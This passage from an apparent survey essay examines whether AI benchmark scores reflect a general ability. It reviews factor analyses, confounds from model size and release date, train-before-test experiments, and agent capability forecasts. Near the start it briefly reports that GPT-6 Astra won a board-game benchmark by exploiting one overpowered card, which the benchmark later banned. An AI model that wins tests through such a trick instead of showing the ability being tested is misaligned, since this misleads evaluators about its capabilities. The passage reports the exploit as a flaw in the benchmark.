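Burnham suggests testing AI models on something unusual that they can't have seen in training, and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Benchmarks on which the best AI models do badly also tend to get more attention, which creates a selection effect.

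Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has some of the required features. AI models repeatedly play a board game so obscure that they are unlikely to have memorized it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little evidence of learning from one game to the next. Ou and Yen's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reported that by October, GPT-6 Astra was getting perfect scores on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans. So even an unfamiliar task can be a poor test of general ability if a single trick is enough to win.

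### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns argues that the dominant dimension is mostly a proxy for the number of parameters. Psychologists developed factor analysis for people, who have no comparable design feature that predicts their results on most tests. AI models have one in their size, but the earlier factor studies left it out of their equations. In Burnell's study, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. In Ilić's study with Gilles Gignac, size accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the general factor. Kearns suspects that a procedure that extracts as much shared variance as possible will pick up size even without the parameter counts.

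He tested this on 4,395 open AI models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. For each subtask, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its parameter count. These curves accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance. When he subtracted the predictions from the scores, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

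Controlling for size therefore removed about a quarter of the average correlation. If size were the only common cause, controlling for it should have removed nearly all of the correlation. But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because two AI models with 7 billion parameters may have learned from very different amounts of text. Controlling for a measure that included the amount of text might have removed more.

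Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, puts size into the factor model as an influence on abilities:

ability = w × log(parameters) + remainder

transformed score = L × ability + error

There are five abilities, so w is a list of five numbers that describe how strongly each one depends on size. The remainder lets two AI models of the same size differ in ability. L and the error are the same as in an ordinary factor model. The transformation turns S-shaped curves into straight lines after allowing for lucky guesses:

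transformed score = log((score − chance) / (1 − score))

where "chance" is the score that random guessing would get. (Kearns also allows a separate shift and stretch for each subtask.)

The table compares this model with a version that uses the same transformed scores but leaves out size.

| Measure of fit | Without size | With size | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index | 0.984 | 0.978 | Higher |
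| Approximation error (RMSEA) | 0.062 | 0.068 | Lower |
| Akaike's criterion | 222,038 | 218,743 | Lower |

Both versions fit well by the usual standards in psychology. The version without model size reproduces the data slightly better, but the version with size does better on Akaike's criterion, which Kearns takes as a reason to prefer it. However, that version is also given the size of every AI model, so its advantage may show little more than that size helps to predict scores.

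Kearns also reports that no single factor dominates in the structured model. Its three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance that the factors explain together, compared with 72% for the largest factor in an ordinary factor model of the untransformed scores. He concludes that model size created the illusion of a general factor.

His results don't support that conclusion. When he transformed the scores but left out size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the structured model. The transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed very little. The factors in these models can also correlate, and those correlations may still reflect a general dimension.

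The factor that rises earliest with model size loads most on simple counting, parsing and judgements of sentiment. Another rises later and loads on sarcasm, humour and everyday causal judgement. A third is found mostly in the largest models and loads on tasks that require keeping track of many steps. If this pattern holds up, size increases several abilities rather than one, and they start to grow at different model sizes.

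### Forecasting a held-out subtask

Kearns also hid one of the 19 subtasks and estimated each AI model's abilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of AI models on the hidden subtask to learn how scores on it depend on those abilities, then forecast the scores of the top 20%. He compared these forecasts with ones made the same way from five principal components, as in the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, and from parameter count alone.

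| Forecast from | Average squared error | Without Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.894 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.995 |
| Parameter count | 3.561 | 2.354 |

The errors are on the transformed scale, not in percentage points. Structured capabilities had the lowest average error, but the difference from principal components was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). Structured capabilities did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, which could easily happen by chance. About 70% of the gap between their averages comes from one subtask, Temporal Sequences, which the last column leaves out. The comparison gives little reason to prefer factors that allow for error over plain components, although Kearns presents it as an improvement.

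The bottom row is more relevant to whether capability dimensions only stand in for parameter count. If they did, parameter count should forecast about as well as they do, but its error was two to three times as large. The dimensions must therefore contain a good deal of information that parameter count doesn't, whether about training data, later fine-tuning or abilities.

### Scale as a cause of ability

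Even a perfect correlation between model size and the general dimension wouldn't settle whether the dimension is an ability, because scale could raise an ability that then raises the scores. Similarly, hours of training predict how much a weightlifter can lift in several different exercises because training builds strength, which is a real ability.

Sloth, the forecasting method of Maia Polo and colleagues, has this structure because its scores depend on model size only through the skills. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* uses the same structure and compares what members of a model family share to a firm's efficiency at turning inputs into outputs.

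Scale is a rival to a general ability only if it improves many separate skills directly. The two accounts can be hard to tell apart, but they don't always make the same predictions. Suppose that a single ability θ drives all the scores, and that it depends on the number of parameters s and training tokens t:

θ = a log s + b log t + family effect

log-odds of success on benchmark i = λᵢθ + constant

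Size then affects benchmark i in proportion to λᵢa, and data in proportion to λᵢb. The λᵢ cancels in the ratio of the two effects, which is therefore a/b on every benchmark. If doubling the size helps twice as much as doubling the data on a maths test, it must also help twice as much on a history test, even if both effects are smaller there.

Existing results are evidence against a single ability through which scale acts on everything. In Sloth, data mattered for knowledge but much less for reasoning. Similarly, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* concludes that patterns specific to each skill describe scaling better than one overall law does. These results are compatible with a few abilities that respond differently to model size and data.

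A difference in how fast scores grow with model size is weaker evidence for separate abilities. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of model size explained 81% of the variance in factual knowledge stored in the models but only about half of the variance in linguistic competence, and knowledge scores rose twice as steeply. One ability could still produce both results if the knowledge test depended on it more strongly and contained less noise.

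In Kearns's structured model, size can affect a subtask only through the five abilities. Adding size this way slightly worsened the model's fit to the data, which suggests that size also affects particular subtasks in ways the five abilities don't capture. The loss of fit is small, so most of the effect of size could still pass through the abilities. Kearns stresses that his data are observational and can't establish causation.

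### Release dates

Developers don't publish the parameter counts of most leading AI models, but the release dates are public. Later models are usually trained with more compute, better data and better methods, so release date is correlated with nearly everything that might raise a score.

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small difference looks like a sign of general ability, but Epoch AI points out that the correlations depend on which AI models have taken the tests. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and Epoch AI writes elsewhere that AI models "separated by years differ on almost any task". Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, has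 results only for AI models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five AI models in common, so a few widely spaced release dates can determine the correlation.

An invented example shows how much the range of release dates can change the correlation between the same two benchmarks. Suppose scores on both benchmarks rise over time along the same trend, and each AI model departs from the trend on each benchmark independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation is the variance due to the trend divided by the total variance. If the release dates cover several years, so that the trend alone spreads scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.80. If the dates cover only a few months and the trend spreads scores with a standard deviation of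 only 2.5 points, the correlation is 6.25/(6.25 + 25) = 0.20.

Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variance in the first factor in the leaderboard data from July 2026. Zhu then predicted each benchmark's scores from release date, subtracted the predictions and repeated the factor analysis. With three factors, the first factor's share of their common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15 that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a large date effect. Among the AI models with known training compute, also controlling for compute made little further difference.

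One factor still dominates after the adjustment, so the passage of time can't fully explain its dominance. That factor may not be a general ability either, because the same AI model can appear in Zhu's data several times at different reasoning settings, and more reasoning probably raises scores on most benchmarks.

Controlling for release date can also remove too much. The date is only a proxy for the things developers changed over time, and Zhu notes that these include real progress. If a general ability has grown steadily from year to year, the adjustment will remove much of that ability along with the confounder.

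### Giving every AI model the same preparation

Developers also learn which tasks people will test, and this can shape how they train their models. A developer might include multiple-choice questions in the training text, for example, or choose a mix of training data because it raises benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls such practices "training on the test task", a term that doesn't include leaking the test questions.

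Researchers compared 56 AI models from before and after November 2023, when developers were beginning to report training models on questions similar to those in benchmarks. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers gave all the models the same extra training on such questions, the gap shrank to half a point on both benchmarks.

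The researchers also created the gap on purpose. Training some of the older models on such questions gave them a lead of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K over copies without this training. The lead disappeared after both groups received further training. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation with release date, because the researchers changed the training and kept the underlying models the same. They suggest that much of the newer models' advantage at a given level of compute came from familiarity with the kind of test.

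If developers prepare their AI models for many benchmarks at once, that preparation could explain why scores correlate, and giving every model equal preparation should then weaken the first component of the score matrix. But if each developer prepares for different tasks, the unequal preparation adds dimensions of its own, and equalizing preparation should strengthen the first component.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ran this experiment on 61 AI models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, making 1,464 copies in all, and then tested each copy on that benchmark's held-out questions.

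| Measure | As released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in first component, all AI models | 70% | 86% |
| Variance in second component, all AI models | 13% | 7% |
| Variance in first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |
| Average agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |

A Kendall's τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of AI models in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means about 88%. Agreement improved after the extra training for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two maths benchmarks had agreed only modestly with each other before it (0.55). Afterwards their agreement rose to 0.84, and benchmarks from different fields agreed nearly as well as those from the same field.

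Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components in ordinary scores may reflect how much each developer trained for particular tasks. This would also explain Burnham's Claude component. But the general dimension grew when preparation was evened out, which is evidence against the idea that uneven preparation produces it. One version of the contingent world remains possible, in which developers' priorities explain the smaller dimensions and something else explains the largest.

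The first component could still reflect scale. The AI models in the study have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold range, and their scores on the first component rise with training compute. Members of the Qwen family share much of their design and training, so size is one of the main differences left between them, and we would expect a single component to account for much of the variance in their scores, as it does here (93%). Most of the benchmarks are also multiple-choice, and none of the AI models is close to today's frontier.

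The general dimension may be closely related to skill at predicting text, which is what the AI models' original training improves. This gives realists a candidate for the ability. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text published in 2025, after all of them had been released. For models without instruction training, rankings on this measure before any extra preparation agreed well with benchmark rankings after it (average τ of 0.78). For instruction-trained models the agreement was only 0.51, perhaps because instruction training makes them worse at predicting ordinary text but better at tests.

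The extra training also changes what the scores measure. They now measure how well an AI model does after a fixed amount of training, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential, rather than what it can do as released. Models could differ along a single dimension of potential and still differ along several dimensions of current ability, just as equally talented students can know different subjects.

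A common training set may simply teach every AI model the same things. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) partly answers this concern with a method that needs no separate training set. The method starts from one example and then applies reinforcement learning to the benchmark's remaining questions. Rankings on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA again came much closer together.

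### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Comparing more released AI models will not be enough to show why one dimension dominates, because larger models also tend to be newer and better prepared for tests. A more decisive experiment would give some copies of one AI model long additional training in a single skill, such as coding. All the copies would then get the same short preparation for tests in other fields, such as law. Differences in their law scores could not come from size or original training, which would be the same for every copy. The short preparation would also keep familiarity with the test format from being mistaken for ability.

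If one ability drives all of a model's scores, training that raises its coding scores should also raise its law scores by a predictable amount. Suppose coding has a loading of 0.9 on the general factor and law has a loading of 0.6. If training raises coding scores by 0.45 standard deviations, it must have raised the ability by 0.5, so law scores should rise by 0.3. If the skills are separate, law scores should not change.

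| What makes scores correlate | Equally prepared AI models of the same scale | Extra training in one skill | A task no developer prepared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | Scores still correlate | Other scores rise in proportion to their loadings | Results follow the general dimension |
| Scale acting on separate skills | Correlations nearly vanish | Unrelated scores stay the same | Results follow scale |
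| Developers working on many separate skills | Correlations nearly vanish | Unrelated scores stay the same | Results don't follow the general dimension |

The column on extra training separates a shared ability from both alternatives. The last column helps to separate scale from developers' work, provided the AI models in the test differ in scale. If coding practice raised maths scores but not law scores, that intermediate result would suggest several abilities that each affect a group of tasks.

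The closest existing evidence is that instruction training consistently raised only one of Sloth's three skills. This is hard to reconcile with the pure form of Burnham's deep world, where any real improvement helps everywhere. But instruction training mostly teaches AI models how to respond to requests. Long training in a demanding skill such as coding would be a fairer test of whether improvement in one field carries over to others.

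## Do the same dimensions reappear in other benchmarks and other populations?

Training experiments of that kind are expensive, but researchers can also test realism with existing scores. If capability dimensions correspond to abilities, researchers who use different benchmarks and different AI models should find the same dimensions. Several groups have analysed quite different datasets and found that most tests correlate positively in all of them, but the groups report anywhere from one to eight dimensions.

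### Counts from one to eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 AI models on 27 HELM tasks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. The factors correlate at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could underlie them. The three-factor model fits poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, while psychologists usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few AI models, and a second, Bayesian analysis grouped the tasks in much the same way.

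*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzed the scores of 591 AI models on 12 tests, chosen to represent four broad abilities from the theory of human abilities. The predicted four-factor model failed because its best fit required negative variances, which are impossible. Ilić and Gignac then tried a general factor behind all 12 tests plus a smaller factor behind the knowledge and reading tests. This model fit acceptably after they let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what these factors explained. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

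In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 AI models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, the largest count among these studies. They gave the factors labels such as long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied principal component analysis to 39 well-known AI models released between 2019 and 2025 and found one dominant component.

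In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using individual answers from more than 4,000 AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They prefer a "bifactor" structure, in which each answer depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark. It predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone. But six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also reached 0.95 and did worse only at reproducing the correlations between questions. Hardy and colleagues therefore had good reason to include a general factor, though that reason came from the correlations and hardly at all from predictive accuracy.

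*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the six benchmark scores from the same leaderboard. It measured "effective dimensionality" by squaring each component's share of the variance, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result is 1 if one component accounts for all the variance, and 6 if six components have equal shares.

| Study | AI models | Tests | Method | Dimensions found | Variance explained |
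|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Exploratory factor analysis | 3 correlated factors | 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Confirmatory factor analysis | 1 general, 1 smaller | 66% (general factor) |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Exploratory factor analysis | 8 uncorrelated factors | Threshold of 85% together |
| Krakauer | 39, of which 19 had complete scores | 14 benchmarks, 5 in the main analysis | Principal components | 1 | 90% |
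| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks, single answers | Confirmatory factor analysis | 1 general, 6 benchmark-specific | No single figure |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 benchmarks, total scores | Principal components | About 1.7 | 76% (first component) |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because those for principal components also include variance that is peculiar to one test.

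### One table, several answers

Researchers could disagree about the number of dimensions even if they all analysed the same scores. Suppose there are two maths tests and two language tests, and that tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8 and tests of different kinds at 0.6. The first principal component then accounts for 75% of the variance, the second, which contrasts maths with language, for 15%, and the last two for 5% each.

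The number of dimensions depends on the criterion. Kaiser's rule gives one, because it keeps only components that account for more variance than a single test does, here 25%. Covering 85% of the variance takes two. The effective dimensionality is 1.7.

The researcher can also rotate the two components, replacing them with two mixtures of them that reproduce the scores equally well. A suitable rotation of the same data gives a maths dimension and a language dimension that each explain 45% of the variance, leaving no dominant general dimension.

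Some of the differences between the studies come from how they choose the number of factors and how they rotate them. Maimon and colleagues set the number with Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. They also assume that the factors are uncorrelated, so whatever is common to all the tasks has to be spread over the eight factors. In Ilić and Gignac's data set, a comparison with random data favoured one factor, but the one-factor model fitted badly.

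### Which tests and which AI models

A factor can appear only if some of the tests depend on it. Burnell and colleagues' language modelling factor rests mainly on four tests of how well AI models predict text. Ilić and Gignac had no such tests, so they couldn't have found it. Nine of their 12 tests use questions from one benchmark, MMLU, and their three knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.98 or more. They acknowledge that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor.

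The factors a study finds depend on the AI models sampled as well as the tests. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), which helps to separate the two factors. This contrast would probably be much weaker in Maimon and colleagues' sample, where all the models had this training.

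A change of sample can reverse a correlation. Across all 4,576 AI models on the leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.50 between MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Among 188 better-known models with more detailed results, the correlation was −0.64. This is partly because the full leaderboard covers a wider range of sizes, and larger models do better on both tests. But when Sha and Zhao controlled for size, the correlation was still positive in the full set (0.32) and negative in the smaller one (−0.63). They suspect that selection or training styles also contribute.

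Differences in instruction tuning may help to explain this. Hardy and colleagues found that, in their leaderboard data, instruction tuning was associated with much higher scores on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and lower scores on the factor specific to MuSR. If developers differ in how much they train models to follow instructions, their models will differ along a dimension with IFEval at one end and MuSR at the other. That dimension could disappear in a sample where all developers used the same training recipe.

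Leaderboards also contain many near-copies. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 entries and kept 591 reasonably distinct AI models. Their results were similar with 1,599 and 2,415 models, which suggests that the general factor doesn't depend on how strictly they removed duplicates.

### Single answers and averaged scores

Studies also disagree because some analyse single answers and others analyse averages over many questions. On a benchmark that tests how well AI models call software functions, Sha and Zhao found that the second component accounted for 26% of the variance when they averaged questions by category, but 5% when they used single answers. This one benchmark is their evidence that averaging inflates apparent dimensionality by up to five times, but the fivefold difference is in the size of the second component, not in the number of dimensions.

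Effective dimensionality is higher when benchmark results are broken down more finely. On MMLU-Pro, it is 1.1 for the 14 subject averages and 6.8 for answers to individual questions. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, it is 1.7 for the six benchmark scores and 4.5 for scores on 43 subtasks, though the subtask scores cover only 188 of the models.

It is easy to see how averaging can hide dimensions. Suppose every pair of questions correlates at only 0.1, whatever the subjects. For averages over n questions, the correlation is

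n × 0.1 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.1)

With 100 questions per subject, this is 0.92. Subject averages then seem to depend almost entirely on one factor, even though single answers seem to depend on a great many, because question-specific effects cancel out in the average.

Counts of dimensions based on answers to individual questions can also be far too high. Sha and Zhao estimate that right-or-wrong scoring roughly doubles their measure, effective dimensionality. The programming benchmark BigCodeBench has the highest value, 29, but only eight of its components are larger than shuffled data would produce. Sha and Zhao also repeatedly split the AI models into two random halves and compared the BigCodeBench components found in each. The first component matched well (an average correlation of 0.86), the second moderately (0.69) and the rest poorly, so only one or two dimensions reappeared across samples.

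### The general factor over time

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed as AI models have developed. He grouped the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) in each.

| Period | AI models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
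| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the results to mean that the general factor was strongest while every developer was scaling up similar models, and weakened when some began to train models to reason at length. This is plausible, but the last row rests on four AI models. With so few, two unrelated benchmarks typically have a correlation of about 0.58, positive or negative, by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that a second factor in this period can't be confirmed statistically.

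The decline almost disappears when the periods are pooled. Krakauer added AI models one by one in order of release, and the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. But when periods are pooled, differences in release date can also raise the correlations between benchmarks. On five benchmarks, removing a linear time trend lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. One factor also remained dominant after Zhu made a similar adjustment.

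Krakauer also removed the first component and examined what remained. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialization beneath the general factor. But arithmetic alone would produce nearly this result. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights on the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each AI model's average score. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, and if all five vary equally, their average correlation has to be about −0.25.

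The pattern of the remaining correlations is more informative than their average. Krakauer labels one pair, MATH and GPQA, "reasoning" and another, GSM8K and HumanEval, "execution." The correlation within the execution pair was fairly stable from one period to the next (0.41, then 0.32), while the correlation within the reasoning pair fell from 0.92 to 0.13. With so few AI models in each period, either figure could be far from the true value.

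Sha and Zhao found related evidence in a much larger sample. They ranked the leaderboard's models by average score and analysed them 500 at a time. Effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that developers of the strongest models prioritise different things, such as reasoning, instruction following or knowledge. The pattern resembles Krakauer's rise and fall, and sampling error can't explain it. But ranking models by strength doesn't show how they changed over time. Grouping models with similar averages also removes much of the variation along the general dimension from every group, so these figures can't be compared with those for the whole leaderboard.

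### Two kinds of planning

A realist might expect at least narrow abilities to be uniform. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested this for planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. They gave 11 open models 1,040 questions of eight types. The models answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or with files for tracking their search.

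Huang and colleagues compared item response models with one to four dimensions. In the usual multidimensional version, strength on one dimension makes up for weakness on another. They also tried a version that multiplies the chances of success:

P(correct) = P(success on dimension 1) × P(success on dimension 2)

The statistical model with the best score on Akaike's criterion had two dimensions and multiplied the chances of success on each. Under this model, an AI model with a 90% chance on one dimension and a 30% chance on the other succeeds 27% of the time, and raising the first chance to 100% would increase this only to 30%. A two-dimensional model that let strength on one dimension make up for weakness on the other scored worse than a model with one dimension.

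The first dimension matters most for questions about single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what would follow from it. The second matters most for questions about the whole problem, such as whether a state can ever be reached or which facts must become true in every successful plan. Larger AI models and models that used step-by-step reasoning did better on the first dimension but hardly any better on the second.

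The two dimensions responded differently to larger models and longer reasoning, which is better evidence for two abilities than the number of dimensions is. Held-out forecasts were slightly better with four dimensions than with two, and going from one dimension to two raised their accuracy only from 84.7% to 86.1%. If a single planning ability were behind both dimensions, larger models and longer reasoning should have improved both. But the largest open models in the study have 27 billion parameters, and some questions about reachability were so hard that nearly every model failed them, so the underlying ability could have improved without affecting the results on those questions.

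### Humans on the same scale

Including people is a harder test than including another family of AI models. Most people find the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. The usual kind of one-dimensional capability model cannot reproduce both results, because it ranks all test-takers in the same order on every benchmark.

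A 2026 Bayesian extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index treats nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. It uses four dimensions: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional model does.

The evidence for exactly four dimensions is weaker than the evidence for more than one. Only 6% of the cells in the table have scores, and repeated runs produced the same four dimensions only with added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything. Even then, four in ten runs placed the groups of people differently. The dimension for older tests may reflect the history of testing more than any ability, because the benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results from recent leading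 models.

So, as Lewis expected, the general dimension found among AI models doesn't extend to people. A person who solves ARC-AGI puzzles easily but fails at GPQA isn't simply lower on the AI models' scale. This is compatible with an ability that AI models have to different degrees, but it counts against calling that ability general intelligence in a sense that covers both people and AI models.

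### How much disagreement a realist can absorb

Differences in the number of dimensions are not a serious problem for realists. The counts depend on each study's rules, rotations, averaging and samples, and Ruan and colleagues used three dimensions and BenchPress used two largely because those numbers forecast well. Realists can also say that abilities form a hierarchy, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, and that each study describes a different level of it.

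If the eight factors of Maimon and colleagues are finer divisions of the three found by Burnell and colleagues, tests that share one of the eight factors should also share one of the three. Some don't. Maimon and colleagues found a maths test and a summarizing test on the same factor, which they call precision and fidelity, but in Burnell and colleagues' analysis maths belongs to reasoning and summarizing to comprehension. TruthfulQA also moves, from a factor with maths in Burnell and colleagues' analysis to one with instruction following in Maimon and colleagues'. The two studies used different summarizing tests and scored some tasks differently, so these mismatches don't clearly refute the idea that the factors form a hierarchy. But if a realist explains every such mismatch as another level of the hierarchy, no factor study could contradict the theory.

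The general dimension appears in some form in nearly every analysis, a much better record than the other dimensions have. It probably also passes the test suggested by Spearman's "indifference of the indicator", which is whether two sets of benchmarks with no tests in common rank AI models in nearly the same order. If every pair of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac correlated at the average of 0.73, the total score on any six would correlate at 0.94 with the total on the other six. A stricter test would give the same AI models two sets of benchmarks that different people designed for different purposes.

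### The same test in people

Psychologists have tested whether different batteries of mental tests yield the same general factor in people. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues analysed three batteries taken by a single group of people and found that the general factors, one from each battery, were completely correlated. In *Still just 1 g* (2008), Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated the analysis with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. Many of these tests measured perception or dexterity and few were verbal, yet nearly all the correlations between general factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, all involved a battery of four very similar pattern puzzles.

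*The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) examines when this agreement fails. In earlier studies, general factors from batteries of 11 or more tests were nearly identical, while those from smaller batteries correlated less strongly. Major analysed batteries of two, four and eight tests and concluded that general factors from small batteries are too inaccurate for theoretical research, especially when they are computed as first principal components. By that standard, Krakauer's four or five benchmarks are a weak basis for conclusions about how a general factor has changed.

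The agreement between batteries fits two accounts of the human general factor. Johnson and colleagues saw it as evidence for a single general intelligence that many different tests can measure. Thomson's model, with its many small elements, predicts the same agreement. Suppose each test draws on a random half of the elements, so that any two tests correlate at 0.5. The total scores on two separate ten-test batteries then correlate at 10 × 0.5 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 0.91. The factors behind those totals, which leave out what is specific to each test, correlate perfectly because both batteries measure how many of the elements a person has.

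*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the positive correlations in this kind of model as essentially an artefact of measurement that would disappear if psychologists could build tests that each measured only one attribute, though it adds that such tests seem impossible to develop. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations* calls the meaning of the general factor "still the subject of a lively debate", with mental energy and mental speed among the proposals. If separate batteries gave nearly identical general factors for AI models too, realists could be more confident that the benchmarks measure something in common, but not that it is a single ability.

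## Do the forecasts hold for later models and unfamiliar work?

Forecasts support realism most when they succeed far beyond the data used to make them. One set of exam questions could predict another for many reasons, but without shared abilities it would be harder to explain how exam scores could predict how next year's AI models will handle office work. Most successes so far have stayed closer to the original data. The registered forecasts of Ruan and colleagues and the BenchPress test on newly released models both needed some of each new model's scores to predict the rest. Bowyer and colleagues found that regression fails on stronger AI models, and that item response models do no better there than a random sample of questions.

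### Forecasts for the start of 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast how well the best AI agents would do about a year later. They used a straight line to predict a capability number from an AI model's release date or training compute, then an S-shaped curve to predict the model's benchmark score from that number.

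They tried two measures of capability, the first principal component of benchmark scores and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and pick the one they prefer. The gap between two models' Elo ratings gives the chance that people will prefer the higher-rated model's answer. A lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance. An Elo rating is therefore also a capability dimension, although it is based on people's preferences.

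To choose a forecasting method, Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 AI models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to forecast the next one. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the record-setting models on six benchmarks.

| Starting from | Direct forecast | Through Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
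| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Forecasts through the first component were the most accurate in both rows. Using Elo instead improved the forecasts from release dates but made those from compute much worse, so an intermediate capability score doesn't always help. Few AI models set records, and some test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are little evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

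Pimpale and colleagues give three reasons for the intermediate step. AI models plausibly have an underlying general capability, the intermediate number may smooth out noise, and more data may be available for each step than for a direct forecast. An instrumentalist can use the same method for the last two reasons alone.

The real forecasts used release dates and Elo ratings because developers no longer published training compute and many leading models lacked some benchmark scores. They therefore test Elo rather than the principal components from earlier sections. The two measures are related but not interchangeable (R² of 0.74).

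Pimpale and colleagues chose three benchmarks for agents: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), and RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning). For the first two, they tested 17 AI models with a simple scaffold, the program that lets a model run commands and edit files. Their low forecasts use only these results, while their high forecasts also include the best published results, often from scaffolds designed for the benchmark. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simple scaffold solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified and the best public one solved 62%, so no single number for the AI model could predict both scores.

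### How the forecasts turned out

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is a fair standard for the start of 2026. It was among the strongest models for agent tasks at the time, and Anthropic reported scores of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and about 82% on Cybench.

| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 81% |
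| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |

The high forecast was about 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues also expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and on Cybench around December 2026. Compared with the S-shaped curves that these dates imply, progress was roughly three months behind on SWE-bench Verified and six months ahead on Cybench. The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was probably far too low, since the benchmark's team measured more than 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 with a minimal scaffold, though not the same one as in the forecast.

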